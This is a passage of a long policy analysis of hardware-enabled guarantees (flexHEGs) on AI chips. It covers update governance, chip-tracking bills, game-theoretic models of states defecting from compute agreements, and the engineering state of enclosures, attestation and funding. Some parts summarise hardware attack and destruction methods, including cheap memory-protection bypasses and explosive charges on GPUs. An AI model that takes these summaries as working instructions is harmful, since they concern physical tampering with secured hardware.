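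Requiring many signatures creates a different problem, because approvers can also block repairs. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw that lets it free many of its own chips from the rules. If that state has a veto, it can refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state the rules do not bind. They think fear of this alone might make a shared ruleset unacceptable to major states. Requiring fewer signatures for repairs would help, but no procedure can always distinguish a genuine repair from a rule change presented as one.

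### What the replies trade away

Most replies reduce some of these dangers by making others worse.

| Reply | Dangers it reduces | Dangers it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that only verify claims | Growing rules, shutdowns from faulty updates, deadlock | Weak promises, because the owner can stop providing evidence |
| Several approvers with vetoes | Growing rules, stolen keys, promises rewritten by a majority | Deadlock and blocked repairs |
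| Baseline rights for owners | Growing rules, deadlock | Permanent loopholes, and weaker limits on patient owners |
| No forced updates | Growing rules, faulty updates, deadlock | Unrepaired flaws, and owners who keep the old rules |
| Public notice before changes | Growing rules, rewritten promises | Slow repairs, while the published code reveals the flaw |

Making updates voluntary protects owners from faulty updates as well as bad rules, because cautious owners can wait to see how an update affects others. But owners can also refuse an update that fixes a flaw that benefits them. Voluntary updates therefore work much better for devices that only back up claims, where other parties can refuse evidence from outdated firmware.

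Aarne and Petrie argue that verification alone gives governments almost no new power, because an owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This argument is good when the demand comes from a foreign government, but weaker when it comes from the owner's own government, which can make the demand legal and forbid data centres to operate without the proof. Aarne and Petrie accept that flexHEGs would make some reporting requirements easier to enforce.

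A faulty update would also do less damage to a verification-only system, but it would still do some. The accelerators would keep working while the guarantee processors could not record what they did. Every party's records would then have a gap at the same time, and rivals could not tell whether a gap was only an accident or had been used to cheat.

Verification still has the most tolerable main weakness, because that weakness is visible. When an owner stops providing evidence, its rivals know that they need to respond. They may get no such warning if a veto holder hides a flaw or an owner exploits a loophole in its baseline. Verification loses this advantage if the owner can forge its evidence or move work to chips that nobody knows about.

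### How chip makers and governments have reacted

People were arguing over remotely controlled chips before anyone had built a flexHEG. In May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill under which regulators would require makers to track advanced chips after export, and would also require that chips without a valid export licence not start. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking requirement.

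China reacted to the idea as if it were already in place. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Taipei Times, 2025). A few days later, White House adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking.

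Nvidia then rejected the whole idea, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Its objection to secret backdoors does not apply to flexHEGs, because everyone would know about the update mechanism and could inspect its code. The worry about hackers does apply, since a public mechanism that can lock every chip is still a valuable target. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers might avoid chips that another government could switch off.

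Location tracking has made more progress. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, the lawmaker, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

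On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool helps them prove the identity and location of their chips during US government inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it.

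Fleet Intelligence is a working example of verification without enforcement. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, but changes nothing. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, it can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. A faulty update to this program should be much less dangerous than a faulty update to one that could lock the accelerator. But one American company controls the service and the chips' owners have to report to it, and the original flexHEG vision ruled out both.

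Nvidia made the announcement just before Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about possible chip smuggling. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. None had yet become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

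The AI Overwatch Act is partly a response to how easily one administration could change export rules, and it would in effect add Congress as another approver. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to these rules, which could make it harder for future presidents to loosen them.

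None of these bills would let the US switch off a chip remotely. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would only reveal where diverted chips were. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting. This would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the current bill left out, so it is weak evidence that a tracking system grows into a control system by itself. It does show that at least one backer of the tracking rules wants to go further, to a system in which a single government would control the licences.

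## Whether states would keep to such an agreement

Even if no approver abused its power, an agreement built on flexHEGs would last only while each state preferred it to racing. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, states, ideally including all those that can make AI chips, would fit flexHEGs to a significant share of their data-centre accelerators and use them to prove they were following agreed norms. In a ruleset-based agreement, all or most of the devices would enforce shared rules that no state could change alone.

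### What leaving would involve

A state could leave a verification-based agreement in a day. It would stop providing evidence, and its chips would keep working. Russia did something similar in February 2023, when it suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

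Under an enforced ruleset, a state that changed its mind could not switch the rules off without the other signatures. It would have to defeat the devices or make new chips without them. Aarne and Petrie expect that making new chips would be gradual enough for others to react. They add that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way. But a state would not need many new chips to break a training limit, since a cluster the size of Meta's could pass 10²⁶ operations in little more than a month.

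| | Verification only | Enforced ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving openly | Stop providing evidence | Break open the devices, or make chips without them |
| Cheating secretly | Hide chips or forge evidence | Find a flaw that frees many chips |
| How rivals respond | Drop their own limits at once | Agree to loosen the rules, or find their own way around them |
| Main danger | A sudden race with chips that were never locked | One state free while the rest are still bound |

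### The game

Appendix B of Aarne and Petrie's report models the choice as a game between two states or blocs. Each can keep to the agreement or defect, which means racing to develop AI as fast as it can. Once either defects, the agreement collapses and both race. The model sets the value of the agreement at 1 for each state and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. It has three other quantities:

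- *W* is the value of winning the race, compared with the agreement.
- *p* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or a loss of control over AI.
- *h* is the chance that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

The first state to defect can expect *W* × (1 − *p*) × *h*, and its rival *W* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*). The agreement is stable if neither gains by defecting first:

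*W* × (1 − *p*) × *h* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that *W* is at most 1.5 and *p* at least 10%. Their figure for *W* is a compromise between two kinds of state. One that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put *W* between 2 and 10, depending on its share under the agreement, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. For *p*, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because the survey didn't assume a race without coordination and probably left out wars that such a race might cause.

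With these values, a state gains by defecting only if *h* is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. The report's main text makes two errors here, though neither matters much because the inputs are guesses. It rounds the threshold to 75%, but a state with a 75% chance would still gain a little by defecting (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 is about 1.01). It also describes winning as worth *at least* 1.5 times the agreement, but the result holds only if winning is worth *at most* 1.5 times the agreement, as the appendix says.

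### When the result fails

This table gives the chance of winning above which defecting pays.

| Value of winning (*W*) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

An entry below 50% means that a state would prefer a race to the agreement even without a head start. The value of winning matters most and is the hardest to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. A government that believed this might put the value of winning, or of stopping a rival from winning, far above 1.5.

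The appendix also states that the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if *p* is greater than 1 ÷ *W*. Its own payoffs imply that the condition should be *p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *W*. The printed condition is too strict when *W* is below 2 and too lenient when *W* is above 2. If *W* were 3 and *p* were 40%, the agreement would count as stable under the printed condition, although a state certain of winning could expect a payoff of 1.8 by defecting.

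Even the correct condition shows only that a state has no reason to defect if it is sure its rival won't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, so that each does better hunting hares if it doubts the other. Suppose that *h* is 70%, that the states choose at the same moment, and that each has an even chance if both race. The first state's payoffs are then:

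| | Rival keeps to the agreement | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps to the agreement | 1 | 0.41 |
| State defects | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The agreement passes the stability test, but a state should keep to it only if it is at least 83% confident that its rival will too. If *h* were 60%, 42% confidence would be enough. If *h* were 74%, the state would have to be almost certain. Fast detection therefore helps more than the main result suggests, because it also reduces how much each side needs to trust the other.

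Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat losing as equal to catastrophe, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the break-even chance would fall from 74% to 61%. They also point out that the model allows only total victory or total catastrophe, and only full compliance or open defection. Real states might refuse one inspection or quietly research ways to defeat the enclosure, and the agreement would have to survive such incidents. A state caught with one secret data centre could offer extra inspections, but its rival would still wonder whether there were others.

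The model also implies that a high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie call this impossible, because a state so far ahead could give up some of its lead to race more safely.

A state that is already ahead is harder to recruit. With an 80% chance of winning and the same values of *W* and *p*, its expected value from racing would be 1.08, so it would stay out of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions. It could do so and still benefit from an agreement, since its own expected value from racing would be only 0.27.

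### Which agreement is more stable

In this model, the better agreement is the one that gives a defector the smaller head start, which Aarne and Petrie think is probably the verification-based one. Its members can drop their limits as soon as they detect a violation, which keeps *h* close to 50%. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly bypassed the devices would race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. If that raised *h* to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.2.

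They think enforcement would be better in one case, if breaking the rules for only a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage. They considered this implausible in April 2025.

The comparison assumes that rivals respond to a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington has typically been reluctant to act on violations because it wanted to protect the negotiating process. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state has nothing to lose by retaliating, because it already gets 0 if it lets its rival win. If defeat were better than catastrophe, a state might prefer losing to joining a dangerous race.

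In Gan's model of a pause in AI development (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the threat to resume is believable only if resuming is better than waiting while the other side advances. In a scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the threat is not believable at first, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. It becomes believable after about six months of safety research. A greater danger can therefore undermine an agreement in Gan's model, whereas it makes one more stable in Aarne and Petrie's. An enforced ruleset would avoid part of this problem, because the devices would keep blocking forbidden work whether or not anyone retaliated.

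### Time and rivals of equal strength

Gan argues that the temptation to defect grows during a pause, whereas Aarne and Petrie treat the defector's chance of winning as fixed. Computing power keeps accumulating, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to reach the frontier. In his main example, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up if it started its programme then, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. Monitoring has to become more intensive as this time shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth.

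Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going for almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. These results depend on invented values, so they are not forecasts. They still show why cheap, automatic evidence from chips would be valuable if it also covered the chips a cheating state would use.

Closely matched rivals have even less time in Gan's model. With as much computing power as the leader, the country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the harm a catastrophe would do, the capability gap and the advantage of winning. Depending on these, both states pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the weaker state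 races. In a fourth case, Aarne and Petrie's stag hunt, either a joint pause or a joint race can last. A race is most likely when the two states are nearly equal in capability and cutting corners can decide the winner.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, parity favours an agreement, because neither state starts with more than an even chance. The disagreement is about how much a state can gain from a short sprint. It would gain little from a sprint on declared chips if devices exposed forbidden training within hours, but its rivals might take months to discover training on hidden chips.

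Evidence that arrives quickly can also cause trouble. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification may prevent a reckless race early on but not near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. It proposes sharing the benefits of winning. Petrie and colleagues describe how flexHEGs could make this possible. The rival would hold sealed chips running the leading state's model, and could use the model privately but not copy or alter it. If the leader could not withdraw that access, the rival would lose less by staying behind.

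None of this helps if governments care mainly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so both states race even though they would be safer if neither did.

### Why arms control is rare

The most useful objection from arms-control research is that inspectors checking for compliance also learn other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why states sign so few agreements, because a state could always allow enough inspection to prove its compliance. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it learned for an attack or an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection meets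 both conditions.

States have sometimes resisted arms inspections because the inspections could help their rivals. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had given up its banned weapons, because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

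The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, negotiated in the 1980s, was an exception. American officials first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept them at their own sites. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted missiles. A flexHEG that proves only that a training run stayed under a limit would work on the same principle.

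Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that if monitoring through a flexHEG revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. They also suggest using a trusted third party, the role the flexHEG is meant to fill, but warn that a rival might infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A backdoor in the guarantee processor would be the equivalent of such infiltration.

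The device would also leave some secrets exposed, because early systems would need registries and inspections that would show rivals how many chips a state had and where to strike them. Like interwar Britain, a state might want to hide how little it had. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst when the restricted item resembles civilian goods or shares a site with military secrets, and both can be true of AI chips. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

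Enforcement adds the danger that a rival might switch off a state's chips, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out because it deals with what the rival might learn. A state that feared a hostile update or a lockout during a crisis could reject a ruleset even if the device revealed nothing. Extending their argument to this danger also favours starting with verification.

Timing may matter as much as design. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make adversaries willing to sign agreements they would otherwise refuse. Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out domestic politics, so it can't predict such an opening. If one lasted only a few years, guarantee processors built into new accelerators could arrive too late, because older chips would still be used for frontier training for years.

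## How far the engineering has got

Rival states that agreed to use flexHEGs in early 2027 would have no finished device to install. Several of the parts were on sale in December 2026, but companies had designed most of them for other purposes, such as protecting a cloud customer's data. The table grades the most advanced version of each part as a product on sale, a prototype or a design on paper, and marks the parts that are still unsolved research problems.

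| Part | Grade in December 2026 | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between accelerators | On sale | Keys controlled by a processor that rival states could audit |
| Guarantee processor | Paper design, with some functions on sale in other chips | An open processor that can watch an accelerator's data |
| Enclosure for an AI accelerator | Prototype, on its makers' word | Published tests by outsiders |
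| Response that destroys the accelerator | Prototype | Sensors to trigger it, and safety approval |
| Cooling through a sealed wall | Paper design | A test at the heat of a current accelerator |
| Automated checks on a job | Paper design for simple checks, open research problem for the rest | A record of the work that an owner cannot fake |
| Updates approved by several states | Paper design | A working device that accepts them |

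### Encrypted links

In April 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within one server. Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and according to VentureBeat it is the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs.

Nvidia's hardware and firmware control this encryption, whereas in a flexHEG the guarantee processors would. Outsiders can also see little of how Nvidia's system works. Only one component, the software module that connects the GPU to the operating system, is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the system from scattered public information and experiments. It offers reasoned guesses about the parts that experiments could not reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) still lists proprietary components and undocumented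 functions among the difficulties for security researchers. A rival state could hardly certify such a system without Nvidia's help.

Nvidia's system also covers only part of the hardware that leading AI companies use. According to elsiejang1, Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and OpenAI announced deals in October 2025 to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. An agreement that relied on Nvidia's features would not cover what these companies did on other chips.

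### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne would build on existing security processors such as trusted platform modules (TPMs), small chips that store keys and help prove which software a computer started with. In November 2025, the company SECQAI announced that it had sent a new TPM design to be made. According to The Quantum Insider's *SECQAI Tapes Out CHERI TPM with Post-Quantum Cryptography for Secure Computation* (2025), the design supports three US standards for cryptography that should resist quantum computers. That would cover the quantum-resistant signatures Petrie and Aarne want, but the announcement is the company's own and marks the end of design work, not a tested chip. A TPM also can't monitor what an accelerator is computing.

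Petrie and Aarne ask for much more, including control of encryption at 800 gigabits a second or more and room for months of logs. At their estimate of 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, three months of logs would take about 78 gigabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary solid-state drive. Most of that storage could be untrusted, as long as a small protected memory made any changes detectable. Each of these requirements looks achievable alone, and the remaining work is to combine them in one open design that outsiders can check.

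AMD's Versal TR, announced in November 2026, is the closest commercial product to a hardened guarantee processor. The chips in this family include FPGA circuits, which Petrie and Aarne suggest using for some or all of the guarantee logic. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that most high-performance chips sit face down in their package, with the bare silicon back facing up. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker who removes the lid can watch circuits switching or cause errors with a laser. AMD bonds a second chip to the back, with sensors that detect physical attacks. The main chip won't start if someone tampers with the sensor chip or removes it.

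The French research institute CEA-Leti showed a similar shield in 2017, but researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences were expensive and highly customised. AMD would sell one as a standard part. Engineers could develop on an ordinary version of the chip that is already available, then swap in the protected one without redoing their design.

Versal TR would protect the guarantee processor but not the accelerator beside it. If an attack stopped the guarantee processor from starting and the accelerator kept working, the owner would escape the rules. The accelerator would therefore have to be unable to run without the guarantee processor, which requires either the accelerator manufacturer's cooperation or an enclosure shared by both chips. AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified kinds of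 attack. The product page doesn't publicly link to the documents that specify them. Independent testing can't begin until samples arrive in the second half of 2027.

AMD has not extended this protection to its server processors. In 2025 researchers defeated those processors' memory protection with a device that cost less than $50. AMD and Intel both said their trusted execution environments were not designed to resist physical attacks. The weakness also affects accelerators, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment on the server's CPU.

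### Enclosures and destruction

At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build an enclosure specifically for AI chips. In a hiring notice by jonathan h, TamperSec says its product stops attackers from making even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, and so from extracting models or disabling governance mechanisms. The notice also mentions work on sensor layers and conductive traces, the same general approach as the meshes in HSMs. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has tested the enclosure, or whether it works at the temperatures a current accelerator reaches.

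An unnamed team listed in the PL Network directory is designing "open, tamper-proof compute hardware" that could check its own use against rules and disable itself after a violation. The team says it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues. These demonstrations are much weaker evidence of security than surviving an attack by a hostile laboratory would be. Petrie and Aarne thought in April 2025 that state attackers could probably defeat even the best enclosures, so "tamper-proof" is best read as a goal.

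Whole sealed servers are also for sale. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a server with full anti-tamper hardware and a Level 4 certificate under the older FIPS standard. This is evidence that a sealed enclosure can hold more than a single card, but the certificate doesn't show that the approach would work for an AI rack that gives off 227 kilowatts. Nobody seems to have published a test of a tamper-sensing enclosure near that heat output.

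The most detailed public experiment tested a way to destroy the chip after its enclosure detects an attack. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, the hardware developer Mehmet reported tests of small commercial explosive charges on Nvidia P100s, an older data-centre GPU. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances work on AI risk, helped to pay for the tests. Of the eight arrangements, four clearly destroyed the chip, three left it intact or had no clear effect, and one only knocked it loose. Mehmet concludes that the method is reliable when the charge is well placed. The failures partly support this, because placement accounted for most of the difference in results.

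The talk's claim that the method is suitable for immediate deployment is hard to accept. According to the talk, someone would still have to build and certify a container that makes the device safe to handle and ship, and owners might need permits. The tests included no enclosure or sensors, so they show only that the response can work once triggered. At the earlier example's rate of one false alarm per thousand enclosures a year, a cluster of 16,000 enclosures would have about 16 accidental explosions a year. Using stored electric charge or antifuses instead would avoid that hazard, but there are no comparable public tests of either on an AI accelerator.

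### Records, licences and updates

The flexHEG reports give the purpose of one working prototype, which is to measure an accelerator's power use at high resolution from outside, without any help from the chip. Power use is the easiest measurement to add to existing hardware but one of the weakest. Kimpson and colleagues later found that even a perfect power meter leaves room for a great deal of hidden work.

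Software can already produce a better record, but relying on it means trusting the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe efforts by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, to prove how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's method, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a session key, which then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor can check the full logs against the signatures, but this means the auditor sees everything in them. A developer can also still do other work without the software.

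A similar chain of signatures can control who may use a model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose models run on other people's machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

1. The program that wants to run the model asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
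2. The CPU and, where required, the GPU sign a statement that ties the challenge to the exact program running and to a key for receiving secrets.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether the certificates are still valid and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the key that decrypts the model, locked so that only that program can use it.

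The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. This resembles the licences in a flexHEG, except that it controls only the model, and the chip can still run anything else. It also enforces one company's conditions, whereas a flexHEG between rival states would need several parties to agree on the conditions.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Outsiders cannot confirm this from the public demonstration, which runs the broker and the program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 test cases check the protocol's logic but do not verify GPU signatures, so a developer would have to test the hardware separately. Even then, a valid signature would not rule out that an attacker had copied the signing key out of the chip, and OPAQUE points to research on such attacks. The standard would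 be far more useful if the chip sat in an enclosure that protected the key.

Checks that keep the developer's work private are further away. Petrie and Aarne want each device to log operations as they happen and then test the log against a claim. With an accurate log, counting operations or linked accelerators should be fairly easy. It would be harder to tell from the log whether a developer was using reinforcement learning or had run a safety evaluation properly.

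The unsolved part is making sure the log is accurate. Petrie and Aarne ask how hard it would be to fake the whole record if an attacker could falsify memory readings but not network traffic. They also ask whether checks can make cheating harder with every operation, so that a single patch to the data would not be enough. Unless these questions have good answers, the software could correctly analyse a false log. If ensuring accuracy proved too difficult, they would fall back on automatic scanning for suspicious patterns.

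Shared control of updates requires less new engineering, since Petrie and Aarne's program for counting signatures is only about thirty lines long. A team could demonstrate it with an FPGA board and a few keys. Applying it to a current accelerator is harder because only the manufacturer signs the firmware, so the manufacturer would first have to agree to any new rule about who must approve updates. There is no public sign that any accelerator maker has offered to share control of updates with governments.

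### The 2025 roadmap

Petrie and Aarne's plan gives an idea of how much work remains. It assumes a major effort by people outside the chip industry, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, and divides the work into four projects.

| Project | Result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A design for existing data centres, ideally tested by hired attackers | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | An assessment of existing network cards, then an open design for future ones | 12–44 |
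| Accurate record of the work | A language for describing operations, and ways to verify each one | About 24 |
| Automated checks | Software that decides whether the combined records support a claim | 14 or more |
| Total | | About 52–92, or more |

Each project depends on the ones before it, but teams could do much of the work at the same time. Record-keeping, for example, could start on a programmable network card with no special security and move to the guarantee processor later. A team of 25 would need about two to four years to do the 52 to 92 person-years of work, which fits the time Petrie and Aarne allow for deployment if integration is easy.

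Staff would account for only part of the larger budget. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, 52 to 92 person-years would cost $13 million to $23 million, already more than the low end of the range. The rest of the larger budget could pay for making chips, trying alternative designs in parallel and combining the four results into one system. Petrie and Aarne don't estimate the person-years needed for that last task, although they call ease of integration the main uncertainty.

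The roadmap puts the guarantee processor on the network card, but Nvidia's Vera Rubin customers apparently can't replace that card with their own, so integration is now less likely to be easy. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and servers, so they could add the processor themselves.

The plan would produce only a tamper-evident device, which could back up claims about past work but not make an openly hostile state follow a rule. Petrie and Aarne give no estimate for the separate project to develop a tamper-responsive enclosure.

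### Who has paid for it

The largest confirmed funding round for flexHEGs came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million, with awards by the end of the year. The final recommendations came to $4.1 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million of this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, gave $1 million, and the investor Blake Borgeson gave $0.4 million.

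| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil, for two projects | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

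Earendil's grants were for a "Security Layers Project" and a "Standards Infrastructure Project". The other grants were for general support, so the list shows little about what each recipient set out to build. The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead if they proved difficult to arrange.

At $250,000 per person-year, $4.1 million would pay for about 16 person-years, less than a third of the roadmap's minimum. Longview Philanthropy later offered another $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and testing by attackers. If Longview spent the full $10 million, the two rounds together would pay for about 56 person-years, roughly the roadmap's minimum. But Longview's call covered many hardware mechanisms, including ones for export controls, and neither funder was paying a single team to build a complete device.

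ARIA, which commissioned the 2025 reports, has since put much more money into a broader programme, *Scaling Trust*. The programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check each other's claims on people's behalf. ARIA has confirmed to applicants that one of the programme's research areas, "Cyber-Physical Primitives", is open to work on tamper-resistant hardware. A flexHEG team could therefore apply, but it would compete with projects on software agents and AI security theory.

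The programme includes the Arena, a testing ground where AI systems will compete on such tasks. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena* (2026) lists a contract of up to £10 million over up to three years. Amodo Design, one of the largest flexHEG grantees, is one of the three partners building the Arena. ARIA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects it to go live in early 2027. The Arena may keep some of the same engineers working on physical security, but it isn't a flexHEG prototype.

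### Deployment times

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. By their own estimates, that was unlikely even if the work had started when the reports came out.

| Route | If work began in April 2025 | If work begins in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to existing accelerators, if integration is easy | April 2027 to April 2029 | January 2029 to January 2031 |
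| Built into new accelerators, until these displace older ones | December 2028 to early 2033 | September 2030 to late 2034 |

Only the fastest case in the table meets the target, and it assumes a fully funded team in April 2025. Later funding was smaller and spread over at least eight organisations. In a 2024 memo, Davidad hoped for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Mehmet's tests and the power meter are prototypes of single parts, and no one appears to have shown the parts working together.

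The two rows measure different things. An added device could bring accelerators already in use under an agreement without waiting for them to become obsolete. If integration proved hard, this would not be possible, and states would have to rely on built-in hardware, for which Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years.

That estimate may be too short. It allows one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading accelerator designs, which Petrie and Aarne call a rough figure. For comparison, Nvidia began researching confidential computing for GPUs about six years ago because one customer asked for it, according to elsiejang1. The first GPUs with the feature date from 2023, and the rack-scale version from 2026. So a willing manufacturer with a paying customer took about three years to reach one chip and six to reach a whole rack. If adding a guarantee processor took as long, the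 total would be 5.7 to 9.9 years, and work that began in January 2027 would finish between late 2032 and late 2036.

One comparison can't establish how long development would take. Designers could now reuse much of Nvidia's work on encryption and attestation, and government pressure might speed up development. But confidential computing helps Nvidia sell chips, while a device that lets governments restrict them might reduce sales.

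For an agreement that had to start sooner, Petrie and Aarne suggest using confidential computing as a stopgap while engineers develop more trusted hardware. They think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major attack on its own chips. For agreements between states, they would add tamper-evident seals and extra sensors, and have intelligence agencies look for attempts to cheat. Given the attack that cost less than $50, the seals and inspections would have to provide most of the security.
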